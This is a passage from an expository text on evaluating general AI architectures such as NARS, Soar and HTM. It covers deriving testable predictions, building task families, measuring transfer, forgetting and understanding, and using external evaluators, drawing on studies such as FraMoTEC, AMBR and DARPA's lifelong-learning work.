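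Laird and colleagues thought the Newell Test might provide a framework for describing and comparing systems in the near term, when experiments comparing whole architectures were not yet feasible. Wang groups the test with other approaches that check a system against a list of desired features, and notes that researchers have not agreed on the features. Such a checklist is useful for finding topics a theory has neglected, but it cannot replace a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

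### Abilities a system ought not to use

"Should" also has a moral sense, since a system may be able to do something it ought not to do. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues want evidence that a general system will adapt its behavior to new situations without changing its core values. For example, a household robot might learn a faster way to clear a table, but it still must not throw away someone's medicine.

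Builders can also write such limits as requirements, but they should keep them separate from the abilities they predict the system will have. A robot that leaves the medicine alone because it cannot pick up the bottle has not shown that it respects the limit.

### From a claim to an experiment

The Ann Arbor workshop produced a procedure for turning a theory into testable predictions. Laird and colleagues distinguish four kinds of claim and say researchers should first decide which kind they are making, because each needs a different comparison. The table applies the four kinds to HTM.

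| Kind of claim | Example for HTM | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an ability | It notices when normal events occur in an unusual order | The system, chance and a narrow baseline |
| A change improves the system | Longer memory makes it better at this | The same system with and without the longer memory |
| The system differs from another | It raises fewer false alarms than Skyline | Both systems on the same series |
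| The system resembles people | It overlooks the same anomalies as a human observer | The system and people on the same series |

Saying that a system has an ability usually means claiming that its design is *sufficient*, so that a system built this way can do the task. Claiming that the design is *necessary* is much stronger, because it rules out every other design. Removing HTM's longer memory could show that HTM needs it, but a different system might detect the same anomalies without it.

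Laird and colleagues thought claims about improvements were probably the most common, because builders are always changing their systems. Their example is the move from Soar 7 to Soar 8, which made Soar more robust and better at learning.

The evaluator next chooses what to vary. One option is to change the system by removing a part, adding or removing knowledge, or adjusting a setting such as the learning rate. Another is to leave the system alone and change its surroundings, for example by adding objects, hiding information, making the results of actions less predictable, or making events happen faster than the system can process them. The evaluator can also change the task so that it has more goals, lasts longer, or requires the best possible solution instead of a good enough one. If several of these change together, the evaluator can't tell which one caused the result.

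The simplest measures are whether the system solves a problem, how good the solution is and how long it takes. Laird and colleagues advise against relying on computing time alone, because a faster machine would make the theory look better. A count of the steps in the system's search is easier to compare. They also recommend tracking how these figures change as the problems grow, since a system that learns for years will have to work with a large body of knowledge.

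Many of the abilities builders care about are too abstract to measure directly. Laird and colleagues list several, and an evaluator can turn most of them into something countable. *Robustness* could be the fall in accuracy after someone deletes a tenth of the system's knowledge. *Taskability*, the ability to take on a new task without a programmer who understands the system's internals, could be the number of tasks, out of 20 new ones, that the system starts correctly from a description. *Instructability*, the ability to learn from another agent, could be the number of lessons the system needs. *Generality* is the hardest to measure because there is no accepted way to measure how different two tasks are, so 20 tasks may amount to the same task repeated.

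Laird and colleagues also want evaluators to measure how much work people put into a system. If researchers measure only performance, they have an incentive to keep engineering the system for the test. A general design is supposed to reduce that work, so the evaluator can set a target, such as 90% correct, and record how much new code, knowledge and training the team needs to reach it. The evaluator can then repeat this for a new task. If the theory is right, the team should need less work than a team building a narrow program for that task.

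Controlling the knowledge a system starts with is much easier within one architecture than between two. To see how much a rule contributes to a Soar agent's performance, an evaluator can run the agent with and without it. Soar and NARS store knowledge in different forms, so giving them "the same" knowledge takes judgment. The practical solution is to publish everything each team supplied, let the other team inspect it, and use tasks that depend mainly on what the systems learn during the test.

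### Checking the assumptions by analysis

Some consequences of a theory can be worked out without an experiment. In *The Evaluation of AGI Systems*, Wang (2010) argued that evaluators should both compare systems with human intelligence empirically and analyze what a model assumes and implies. Both are needed because a system may pass a test through something its theory never mentions, as HTM's threshold rule shows, and a consistent theory can still produce a program that is too slow to use.

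In his later work on NARS, Wang separates design choices that analysis can settle from those that need testing. If two versions of NARS differ only in that one has a richer language for expressing beliefs or more rules of inference, he counts that one as more intelligent without running either. Most of the harder choices concern how NARS divides its time and memory among tasks. Analysis can settle some of these too, but the builders have to test a choice when the best option depends on the situation.

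The condition "otherwise the same" is often hard to meet. An extra rule lets NARS draw more conclusions in principle, but it also gives NARS more inferences to choose from when time is short. Analysis can show that the rule makes a conclusion possible, but only a test can show whether NARS reaches it in time. Wang suggests comparing the system's answers, or snapshots of its memory, at different moments and with different amounts of storage.

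He adds two rules that help keep prior content out of the result. First, gains from training do not count as improvements in the design. Second, test tasks should depend as little as possible on any one domain, so that systems with different bodies can take equivalent versions. For example, if the theory predicts that a system can learn to combine two actions into one, a robot with wheels and a robot with an arm can each try this with its own actions.

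### A worked example

Ledger, a system invented here to show how the steps fit together, learns to recognize objects from pictures. Its builders say it can keep learning new objects without forgetting old ones.

| Step | What the team writes down before the test |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A system forgets because new learning overwrites the storage that holds older knowledge |
| Mechanism | Each object has its own compact record, and a sorting part decides which record a picture belongs to |
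| Predicted ability | Ledger can learn new objects and still recognize the earlier ones |
| Task | Learn 40 unfamiliar objects, five at a time, from 30 pictures each |
| Measure | Accuracy on each group just after learning it, and on the first group again at the end |
| Narrow baseline | A program that stores pictures and picks the closest match |
| Pass mark | At least 80% on average for newly learned groups, and a loss of no more than 5 points on the first group |
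| Result against the theory | A larger loss, or an equally small loss without separate records |

The evaluator can use the baseline to improve the task before Ledger takes it. If the first draft sets no limit on storage, the baseline can keep all 1,200 pictures, so it forgets nothing and may well pass with no theory behind it. The evaluator therefore limits every program to the space of 200 pictures. This is fair to Ledger, because its builders say that each record needs no more space than five pictures. The baseline can keep every picture when it has seen only five objects, but by the end it has room for just five of the 30 pictures of each object. In a trial run with practice objects, its accuracy on the first group falls from 90% to 70%, well short of the pass mark.

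The evaluator also has to keep the question equally hard throughout. At the start, Ledger chooses among five objects, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. If it had to choose among all 40 at the end, its accuracy could fall because it had more options to choose from, even if it had forgotten nothing. So both times, the evaluator asks which of the original five objects is in the picture.

The test requires new objects because a system that learned almost nothing would have almost nothing to forget, and would pass a test that measured only how much it forgot.

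The pass mark of 5 points comes partly from the theory. Ledger's teacher names the object in only one picture out of ten, and the sorting part files the rest. The builders expect the sorting part to put about 1% of later pictures in an older object's record. Ledger sees 35 × 30 = 1,050 pictures after the first group, so it should misfile about ten. The builders calculate that these errors would lower the score on the first group by at most 3 points.

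The other 2 points allow for chance. One run gives only 100 answers on the first group (five objects with 20 test pictures each), so the evaluator does 20 runs, each with a fresh copy of Ledger and new objects. That gives 2,000 answers at the start and 2,000 at the end. If accuracy is around 86% and the answers are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so two standard errors are roughly 2 points. Answers about the same object tend to be right or wrong together, so the evaluator should check this estimate against the variation between runs.

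To control prior content, a computer generates the objects after the builders have stopped changing the code. If Ledger uses pretrained image software, the baseline gets the same software. The baseline also gets the names for all its pictures, which makes it harder to beat.

Finally, the team builds a version of Ledger in which all the objects share one store of the same total size. They predict that this version will lose at least 15 points on the first group.

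| Accuracy on new objects | Loss with separate records | Loss with a shared store | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 2 points | 24 points | Both predictions hold |
| 86% | 14 points | 24 points | Separate records help, but less than the theory predicts |
| 86% | 2 points | 3 points | Ledger remembers well, but separate records are not the reason |
| 45% | 1 point | 2 points | Ledger fails, having learned too little to test its memory |

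Builders are most likely to report the third row as a success. Ledger has met its pass mark, and a customer who only wants a program that remembers objects can be satisfied. But the result contradicts the theory that separate records prevent the forgetting, and this was discovered only because the shared-store version was tested too.

Analysis along Wang's lines shows how Ledger's computing and storage needs grow with the number of objects, which the test cannot show. If Ledger compares each picture with every record, 40,000 objects require a thousand times as many comparisons and a thousand times as much storage as 40. If the builders claim that Ledger can go on learning for a lifetime, they need to explain how it would handle this growth, even if it does well with 40 objects.

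### When the theory is too vague

If Ledger's builders had said only that it "learns flexibly, as people do", an evaluator could not derive the test from that description. People also forget, so good retention and heavy forgetting would both fit. The builders could accept any result, and any task the evaluator chose would test the evaluator's interpretation of the description.

Builders can go wrong at any step in this chain. They may describe a mechanism in detail but not say what it should enable the system to do. They may predict an ability that does not depend on their mechanism, so a pass would support rival theories just as much. They may also set the pass mark too low. If Ledger's builders allowed a loss of 30 points, the baseline would meet that part of the requirement.

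A vague claim about a system sometimes appears alongside one precise enough to test. In the forum thread about well-known benchmarks, the user defending HTM called it very powerful at mapping changes from one state to another, which is too vague for any experiment to contradict. The same user also said that HTM can learn such a change from a single exposure. To test this, an evaluator could show HTM a new pair of events once, present the first event again, and see whether HTM predicts the second. The builders would still have to say how many pairs HTM can learn this way and how many other events may come in between.

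To make a vague claim precise, the evaluator can ask the builders which result would surprise them, which part they could not remove without losing the ability, and what a simpler program would get wrong. If the answers still allow several interpretations, the evaluator should write each one as a requirement and have the builders choose before anyone runs the system. If the evaluator chooses alone, the builders can accept the interpretation if the system passes and reject it if the system fails.

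If this doesn't produce a requirement, the evaluator should report that the theory was too vague to test, which is neither a pass nor a failure. The report should name the step that failed, for example "the builders could not say which abilities depend on the sorting part". The evaluator can still run tasks and publish the scores, under a heading that describes them as a record of what the system can do. The report should also say how many chances the builders have had to make the theory more precise. A missing prediction is normal in the first months of a project, but after several rounds of funding it is a good reason to doubt that the builders have a theory to test.

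## Building the tasks and measuring learning, transfer and understanding

A requirement usually covers more situations than anyone can test. Suppose a robot's builders predict that, after learning to drive one car to a target, it will need less practice than a beginner to drive a different car. One success with a second car would not confirm this, since the two cars might be almost identical. The evaluator needs a set of related tasks and must know how they differ.

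A good way to build the set of tasks is to ask the system's builders what each change to the original task should do. They will probably say that repainting the car should make no difference, and that a heavier car should take some extra practice, but less than starting from scratch. They may expect the robot to fail at first with reversed steering and then recover. Each answer gives a group of tasks with a predicted result.

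The hard part is knowing how much each change matters. If the robot adapts at once to a car that is 10% heavier, it may be very adaptable, or the extra weight may hardly affect the drive.

### What a theory of tasks would supply

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) contrasts AI with aircraft design. An engineer who needs a plane to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours can use physics to turn that task into preliminary design requirements. The engineer can then raise the wind speed in a simulation by a known amount and interpret the effect, because physics explains what wind does to a wing. AI researchers pick tasks such as board games and question answering one by one, with no general account of how the tasks relate to each other.

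A "task theory" would have to supply six things:

- a way to compare tasks, whether or not they are similar
- a way to move between a general description of a task and a concrete version of it
- estimates of the time, energy and other resources a task requires, and of what errors cost
- measures of complexity, such as how much of the situation the system can observe and how late feedback arrives
- a way to break a task into its smallest parts
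- a way to construct new tasks by combining old ones, varying them or following a specification

The theory would describe the *task-environment*, meaning a task and the surroundings in which the system must do it. The surroundings include the system's body but not its "controller", the part that learns and decides.

Thórisson and colleagues give a small example. A car with a mass of 2 starts at position 2 on a frictionless surface and must pass position 10 within 5 seconds. It has 10 joules of energy and must have some left at the end. The controller sees the car's position and sets the power, up to 10 joules per second. Because the rules are explicit, an evaluator can work out what is possible before any system tries the task. Thórisson and colleagues calculated the fastest and slowest plans below, and the middle one follows from the same equations.

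| Plan | Arrival | Energy left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power for 1 second, then coasting | 2.86 seconds | None | Fails, because the energy has run out |
| 2 joules per second throughout | 4.16 seconds | 1.68 joules | Succeeds |
| 0.15 joules per second throughout | 9.87 seconds | 8.52 joules | Fails, because it is too late |

Suppose the evaluator doubles the car's mass. At 2 joules per second, the car would take about 5.2 seconds and miss the deadline, so a controller that repeats its old plan will fail. The evaluator knows the size of this change, as the aircraft engineer does when changing the wind speed.

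Thórisson and colleagues hope that a task theory will remove the need for one standard set of tests for all systems. Researchers could test each system on tasks that suit it and still compare the results, because they would know how the tasks relate to each other.

The driving example doesn't support that hope yet. We can calculate the least time and energy the drive requires from physics, but not how many attempts a learner needs to find a good plan. Learners may also differ in how easily they adapt to a heavier car, whereas wind acts on every wing by the same laws. Thórisson and colleagues acknowledge that no task theory exists and that researchers would have to build it piece by piece.

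### Composing tasks in FraMoTEC

Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, in *FraMoTEC*, present an early attempt, a Python program that assembles simulated physical tasks from small parts. To build a car race, a designer would go through these steps:

1. Create an object, the car, with a position, speed, mass and friction. The program updates its motion by ordinary mechanics.
2. Attach a motor. The controller decides how much power to send to it.
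3. Attach a sensor that reports the car's position, with added noise or limited precision if the designer wants them.
4. Add any rules that go beyond the built-in mechanics. One such rule makes the car lighter as it burns fuel.
5. Set a goal, which consists of a target value, a tolerance and a time limit.
6. Limit the total time and energy.

The race becomes a parking task if the car has to stop between two points instead of crossing a line. The designer can also group several parts into a reusable unit, for example to swap one kind of car for another without rebuilding the track.

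The designer can scale nearly everything in the task, including the distance, friction, sensor noise, number of objects and energy budget. The designer can also set a range for a starting position or a target and let the program choose values at random. The system then faces many versions of one task and can't pass by memorizing a single solution.

Thorarensen and colleagues first tried a SARSA learner, a standard program that learns by trial and error from rewards. It could run the motor at full power in either direction or turn it off. It practiced on easier versions of each task that started closer to the target, then had 200 attempts at the full version while still learning. One task was the race, with limits of 60 seconds and 5,000 joules. The other was a "locking plotter", where the learner had to move an object to the right position and then switch on a plotter. The object could not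 move while the plotter was on, so switching it on too early left the object stuck in the wrong place.

They also wrote a controller by hand for the plotter task. It drove toward the target at full power and switched on the plotter when it was close enough. It performed much better and more consistently than SARSA but did not improve over its 200 attempts. This narrow baseline shows that a high score on the plotter task doesn't require learning.

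To study scaling, Thorarensen and colleagues gave another handwritten controller a task with 10 objects to move and then one with 20. The larger task took more time and energy, but not twice as much. They took this as a sign that the controller copes well with larger tasks, though they conceded that it might partly reflect how the task was built. An evaluator could find out by comparing the results with the minimum time and energy for each size. But FraMoTEC did not yet give evaluators a way to predict how adding an object or a goal changes those minimums, as an aircraft engineer can predict how wind speed affects a plane.

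The same research group later built another test platform, which Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2020), in *SAGE*, designed for a broad range of learners.

### Separating the task from the learner

FraMoTEC can change a task in many ways, but it can't rate how complicated the resulting task is. Belenchia (2021) tries to fill this gap in *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* with diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. The designer marks which variables the controller can set, which it can observe and which must reach a target.

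One of Belenchia's examples is the cart-pole task, a common exercise in machine learning. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The controller can set only the push, but it can observe the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation speed of the pole. The goal is to keep the cart's position and the pole's angle within fixed limits.

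Belenchia then separates *intricacy*, which depends only on the task, from *difficulty*, which also depends on the learner. He prefers to measure intricacy as the smallest number of causal models that cover every relation leading to a goal. Difficulty takes into account what the learner already knows, so it falls as the learner becomes familiar with the task.

Suppose three switches control a lamp, and only one of their eight combinations turns it on. Adding 997 switches that aren't connected to anything leaves the intricacy the same but may raise the difficulty. A learner that flips one switch at a time could waste hundreds of tries on the unconnected ones, but one that resets all 1,000 at random still has a one-in-eight chance on each try.

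The diagrams also show how to divide a task into subgoals, one for each independent mechanism. A bicycle lock with three separate number wheels has three subgoals. If one wheel sets two of the digits together, the lock has only two subgoals.

For the robot driver, a heavier car changes the value of a variable but adds no new causes, so the intricacy stays the same. A crosswind adds a cause that the robot has to learn about, while a flashing light at the roadside adds only a distraction. If the robot copes with the heavier car but not with the crosswind or the light, the evaluator has a much better idea of where to look for the fault.

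Intricacy is less useful for comparing unrelated tasks. Belenchia accepts that a more detailed description of a task gives it a higher intricacy, so two evaluators who describe the same lock in different detail will get different numbers. Their numbers are comparable only if they agree on the level of detail, which is easy when comparing two locks but hard when comparing driving a car with washing dishes.

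Belenchia proposed giving NARS, AERA and a reinforcement learner tasks of increasing intricacy to see where each fails, but he did not run the tests. Talevi (2023) discusses intricacy and difficulty in a later thesis, as background to a definition of meaning. This work has produced useful ways to vary a task, but not the common scale that Thórisson and colleagues wanted.

### Measuring learning and transfer

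Once the tasks are built, the evaluator can measure how training on one affects performance on another. Bieger and colleagues write P(X, A, K) for the performance of system A with knowledge K on task X. Performance can combine accuracy with speed and energy use, so the evaluator has to set the formula beforehand.

When only one system is under test, A can be left out. K can then be replaced by the training that produced it, so that [4X, 6Y] means four hours of practice on X followed by six on Y. The main measures look like this:

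| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How quickly does the system learn X? | P(X, [tX]) as t increases |
| How well does it do Y after training only on X? | P(Y, [tX]) |
| Does extra training on X help with Y? | P(Y, [sX, tY]) − P(Y, [tY]) |
| Is X worth part of a fixed budget of t hours? | P(Y, [sX, (t − s)Y]) − P(Y, [tY]) |
| How much of X does it forget while learning Y? | P(X, [sX]) − P(X, [sX, tY]) |
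| How robust is its knowledge of X? | P(Y, [tX]) as Y becomes less like X |

The first row of the table is the learning curve, which corresponds to Wang's S(t) for a single task. Bieger and colleagues give no separate formula for forgetting, but they say that similar methods apply, and the formula in the table follows the same pattern.

In an invented example, X is driving on a dry track and Y is driving on ice. After ten hours on ice, the system scores 0.60. If it instead spends four hours on the dry track and six on ice, it scores 0.75. The total practice time is the same, so the transfer is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15.

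The sign of the transfer effect can change with a longer budget. For example, the dry track might teach the system to steer, which helps early on, but also to brake late, a habit it never quite loses.

| Total practice | Ice only | Four hours dry, the rest on ice | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 15 hours | 0.74 | 0.79 | +0.05 |
| 20 hours | 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
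| 30 hours | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

A team and a critic could reach opposite conclusions about how well the system transfers knowledge if the team reported only the first row and the critic only the last. The theory should determine the budget. If the builders say that earlier experience helps their system learn faster at first, ten hours is a fair test. If they say it makes the system better in the long run, the 30-hour result contradicts them. In either case, they should publish the whole table.

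If the evaluator adds the four dry hours to a full ten hours on ice, the score is 0.79 and the gain is 0.19, but the system has had 14 hours of practice. This comparison shows whether earlier experience is useful to a system that already has it. To test whether the experience is worth acquiring, the evaluator uses the fixed budget.

Bieger and colleagues also suggest measuring the time needed to reach a chosen score. In the example, the system needs almost 16 hours on ice to reach 0.75, but only six if it first spends four hours on the dry track. Training on the dry track first therefore saves almost ten hours of driving on ice and almost six hours overall. A teacher deciding whether to teach part of a task separately would want the overall figure.

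### Forgetting in the cart-pole task

*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) measured forgetting by having five programs learn the cart-pole task, relearn it with the controls reversed, and then return to the original controls. Four of the programs were reinforcement learners, and the fifth was a version of NARS. In the main experiment, the controls changed after a program had kept the pole up for an average of at least 195 steps (3.9 seconds) over 100 consecutive attempts.

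All five did much worse when the controls were reversed. When the original controls were restored, only NARS did about as well as it had at first. Eberding and colleagues took this as evidence that NARS had kept its earlier knowledge while the others had lost theirs.

After each change of controls, two of the reinforcement learners, both Q-learners, did badly at first but then met the success criterion faster than when they had first learned. An evaluator who measured only the initial drop would count them as forgetful and miss the improvement in relearning time. A theory that predicts good retention should therefore specify whether it means a small initial drop or fast relearning.

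Forgetting also depended on how long the learner trained under changed conditions. Eberding and colleagues trained one reinforcement learner for 250 attempts with normal controls, then for 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 attempts with reversed ones. The longer it trained with reversed controls, the worse it did when the normal ones returned. A single forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the training in between.

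In another version, a signal indicated whether the controls were reversed. The paper reports that the signal helped NARS and two reinforcement learners. Without it, a program may still have the right knowledge but fail to detect when to use it, so an evaluator should try both versions before attributing a poor result to forgetting.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. NARS could not use continuous measurements, so the researchers divided each of the four observed variables into four ranges, with boundaries close to the point where the pole is balanced. This left NARS only 256 situations to tell apart. One of the Q-learners also received ranges, but had to tell apart 2,592 situations, and the other three programs received the raw numbers. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that dividing variables this way puts the designers' knowledge into a learner. The NARS result is encouraging, but the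 test should be repeated with the same ranges for every program that can use them.

### How performance changes away from the training task

To measure robustness, the evaluator trains the system on a task and then tests it on increasingly different versions. The robot driver might train in still air and then face winds of 5, 10 and 15 meters per second. A slow decline in performance would suggest that its knowledge is robust, while a sudden collapse at 5 meters per second would suggest that it had only learned a routine for still air. Bieger and colleagues also recommend testing faults inside the system, such as damaged memory or a failed component.

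A score of zero needs a closer look, because the system may have broken down or it may have sensibly stopped the car and asked for help. If stopping is the right response to a dangerous wind, the scoring formula should reward it.

Tests that differ only in wind speed are easy to order, but tests that differ in several ways are much harder. Bieger and colleagues suggest describing each task by a set of numbers and calculating the distance between tasks, but the result depends on the units. Suppose one new task adds a meter to the route and another adds two kilograms to the car. In meters and kilograms, the task with the heavier car is further from the original. If the evaluator records the route in centimeters instead, the task with the longer route is 100 units away and the other is still two. Wang (2022) points out more generally that people may be able to compare two things without having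 a natural unit to measure them. Until someone finds a good unit, evaluators should vary one property at a time and draw a separate curve for each.

### Testing whether a system understands

A system can do well on a task without understanding it. Bieger and colleagues mention image-recognition networks that rival people on ordinary pictures but are easily fooled by nonsense images. They propose testing whether a system understands a phenomenon by having it predict the phenomenon, achieve goals that involve it, explain it and recreate it.

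A test could use a greenhouse where a timer turns on a warning lamp and, ten seconds later, the sprinklers. A system could pass any one part of the test without knowing that the timer controls both.

| Part | Task | How a system could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Say when the sprinklers will start | It has noticed that they follow the lamp |
| Achieve goals | Keep the plants dry tonight | It has memorized which plug to pull |
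| Explain | Say why the sprinklers start | It repeats a sentence from its training text |
| Recreate | Build a working copy | It copies every part without knowing which ones matter |

A system can make correct predictions from correlation alone. If it thinks the lamp starts the sprinklers, it will still predict perfectly when they run. But if asked to keep the plants dry, it may remove the bulb, which won't stop the sprinklers. To achieve goals reliably, it has to know what causes what, although a memorized trick can work in familiar conditions. Bieger and colleagues regard explaining a phenomenon as stronger evidence of understanding, and re-creating it as perhaps the strongest. The evaluator can make copying harder by removing the timer and supplying different parts.

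Belenchia tried part of such a test on NARS with a story about a firing squad. A court gives an order, a captain passes it on, and two soldiers shoot. When told that soldier A had fired, NARS correctly concluded that soldier B had fired too. But if soldier A fires on his own initiative, you can't infer from his shot whether soldier B received an order. Belenchia could not ask NARS about cases like this, because at the time Narsese had no way to express an action that breaks the usual chain of causes. NARS passed the prediction questions, but they did not test whether it could reason about interventions.

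Goals and recreation are the easiest parts to score, because the evaluator can check the outcome. For goals, Bieger and colleagues would accept a plan that works when someone else carries it out, so that a system doesn't lose marks for being physically clumsy. Predictions are harder to score if the system doesn't report them. The evaluator can then create a situation in which a correct prediction would lead to different behavior from a wrong one, or look for the prediction in the system's internal records.

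Bieger and colleagues think explanation may be the hardest to measure. Most systems can't explain themselves in terms people understand, but they may still have a good model of the causes. Even a system that stores its knowledge as readable symbols may use too many of them for a person to follow. They suggest building general systems that can explain and summarize their own reasoning. Language models present the opposite problem. They produce explanations easily, but the evaluator has to find out whether those explanations have anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

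Evaluators can score each of the four parts from 0 to 1 but should report the scores separately, because Bieger and colleagues require some success on every part and an average could hide a zero.

### Common causes of misleading results

Tasks of unequal difficulty can make one system or one kind of training look better than it is. Suppose a system scores 0.60 on two tasks where perfection is 1, but random actions earn 0.50 on one and 0.10 on the other. It has covered a fifth of the distance from chance to perfection on the first task and more than half on the second. Bieger and colleagues say that averages across tasks make sense only after correcting for these differences in chance scores and for the tasks' size and complexity. Similarly, if task Y is easier than task X, a high score on Y after training on X may have nothing to do with the training, so the evaluator also needs an untrained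 system's score on Y.

Some systems do badly because they aren't trying to do the task. Bieger and colleagues compare this to leaving a child alone with a multiple-choice IQ test. The child may answer the questions, tick the boxes in a pretty pattern or ignore the test. If evaluators assume that a system wants to succeed, they can use its mistakes to find gaps in its knowledge, and if they assume that it is competent, they can use its actions to work out what it wants. They can't infer both from the same behavior, so they should include an easy task that the system has already shown it can do. If it fails that too, the incentives or the instructions are probably at fault.

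With too few runs, chance differences can look like transfer. In the driving example, suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.20. With five runs for each kind of training, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13, so a transfer of +0.15 could easily be luck. With 30 runs each, the standard error falls to about 0.05, and the same result would be convincing. Eberding and colleagues ran most of their programs 30 times in the main experiment, but ran one reinforcement learner only 10 times and NARS only five. They justified the five runs by saying that NARS behaves deterministically. But repeating a run adds no information if the program always does the same thing from the same start, so the evaluator has to vary the starting position or the order of events to find out whether the result holds more generally.

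Finally, a task may be new to the builders but not to the system. Researchers have used the cart-pole task since at least 1983, so a system trained on large amounts of text and code has probably seen solutions to it. Reversing the controls is better than changing the length of the pole, because a known solution could still work with a different pole. A task with a new causal structure is better still. As with Ledger's objects, the evaluator should generate the final versions only after the system is finished, and should also test an untrained copy on them. If the untrained copy does well, the score comes from prior content and the task can't measure learning.

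## Having outsiders design and run the tests

A development team that derives its own requirements, builds its own tasks and grades the results can slightly favor its system at every step, even if everyone involved is honest. One remedy is to have external evaluators design or run the tests. They study the system's theory, work out what the system should do if the theory is right, and write tests that the builders don't see before the run.

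In a proposal close to the first half of this one, Bieger and colleagues wanted researchers to build tests that fit each system's nature and its developers' aims. They also pointed out that different people may want to evaluate a system, including users, teachers and rivals looking for weaknesses. The external-evaluator proposal adds a rule about who does each task and when they do it.

Four research programmes have tried parts of the practice, but none has tried all of it. One compared models of human thinking, two tested learning systems, and one tested theories of consciousness.

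### Holding back some of the answers

Around 2000, the US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored AMBR (Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation), a comparison of programs that imitate human performance. The armed forces wanted more realistic simulated people for training. *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (Gluck, Pew and Young, 2005) describes how the moderator, BBN Technologies, designed the experiments, supplied the simulation and collected data from people doing the tasks. Four teams then built models of the same tasks, each using its own cognitive architecture: ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar, which adds a model of perception and movement to Soar.

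Before the modeling began, BBN held a workshop where the teams learned about the task and could point out constraints of their architectures. BBN then gave the teams the human results, and they built models to reproduce those results. At the end, a panel of experts met with everyone to compare the models.

The first task was a simplified form of air traffic control in which people had to do several things at once. Gluck and Young (2001), in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, report that all four models came close to the trends and averages in the human data. But the teams had those data while building their models, so they could adjust the models to fit. Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, warn that a powerful enough model will fit even the random noise in one data set and then fail on the next. According to the National Academies' *Micro-Level Formal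 Models*, critics often say that Soar has so many adjustable settings that many different models can fit the same results.

A later round included a stricter test, which Gluck and Pew describe in a paper also called *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*. Pilots asked to change altitude, and the controller had to learn from feedback which requests to accept. The right answer depended on the aircraft's fuel, its size and the turbulence. For some people, one of these properties determined the answer. Others had to learn a rule with exceptions, and a third group had no rule to learn and had to memorize the answers. The controllers also had 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to hand over to neighboring controllers. This made nine conditions, with ten people in each, and everyone completed eight ten-minute scenarios.

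The teams again received the human learning data as soon as BBN had them. They did not receive the results of a final transfer test, which their models had to predict. In that test, people judged aircraft with values they had never seen and got no feedback. For instance, if fuel had always been at one of two levels, a new aircraft might have a level in between. Campbell and Bolton say that comparing how well the models fitted the learning data with how well they predicted the transfer data shows how difficult the transfer responses were to predict.

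Even with held-back data, an evaluator needs to decide what counts as a match. Campbell and Bolton point out that ordinary significance tests are designed to detect differences, so finding no significant difference does not show that a model behaves like people. Suppose error rates in one AMBR condition varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten people, the standard error of their average would be about 4.7 points, and a model whose error rate was off by nine points could still show no significant difference. An evaluator should set the largest acceptable gap in advance and test enough people, or run the system often enough, to detect a gap of that size.

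Reusing earlier models also made AMBR's results harder to interpret. The EPIC-Soar team reused its earlier air traffic model and added an existing Soar model of concept learning. This was sensible engineering, but it means that the result did not come from the architecture alone. Warwick, in *Comparing the Comparisons*, asks how much of a finished model comes from the modeler, and treats a good fit as the minimum for entering a comparison, not as a way to pick a winner.

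BBN picked the tasks because they required abilities that few architectures had and because the Air Force had a use for them. It did not derive the tasks from the theory behind ACT-R or EPIC-Soar. The teams knew what the task was and wrote models specifically for it. A stronger test would hide the task. *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI* (Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick, 2010) describes a later challenge that partly did this. Models had to keep the water in a tank at a target level, and the organizers also judged them under conditions that had not been used to develop them.

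### Shared measures and tests borrowed from infants

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2017 to develop systems that keep learning after they go into use. The systems ran in different simulated worlds, so their scores were hard to compare. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) sets out five measures that apply to all the systems. Three cover forgetting and the transfer of knowledge between earlier and later tasks, in both directions. The other two compare the system with a "single-task expert", an equivalent system trained on only one task.

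Suppose the expert levels off at a score of 80 after 1,000 attempts and the lifelong learner levels off at 72 after 400. The lifelong learner has reached 90% of the expert's level with 40% of the practice. Both figures are worth reporting because a single ratio may not separate learning speed from final level. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022), which applies the measures to an agent for real-time strategy games, explains that a relative performance above 1 can mean faster learning, a higher final level or both.

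This kind of comparison suits early general designs because low absolute skill doesn't count against them, but it is easy to abuse. If the expert scores 10 and the lifelong learner scores 12, the ratio of 1.2 looks good even though both systems are nearly useless. The builders also have little incentive to train the expert well, so the evaluators should train it themselves and publish the raw scores.

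*L2Explorer* (2022) describes a test world for such systems that separates periods of learning from periods of evaluation. It logs performance in both, and public software calculates the five measures from the logs. An outsider can recalculate every score without understanding the architecture, but someone still has to work out which scores a particular theory predicts. For example, Ledger, the invented system that keeps a separate record for each object, should forget very little, but separate records give no reason to expect that learning new objects will improve its memory of old ones.

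DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018, took its test designs from developmental psychology. Part of the programme aimed to match what infants up to 18 months old understand about objects, places and other agents. Psychologists can't ask infants what they expect, so they measure how long the infants look. An infant who sees a ball roll behind a screen tends to look longer if the ball seems to have vanished when the screen drops. In the machine version, a system watches a possible event and an impossible one, and should rate the impossible one as more surprising.

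These tests had a clear advantage over a builder's own because psychologists had developed the method to study babies and had no stake in any AI architecture. But the tests were still common ones, derived from a theory of infants, so a system that learned about objects in a very different order from a baby could fail them without contradicting its own theory.

### Fixing predictions before collecting the data

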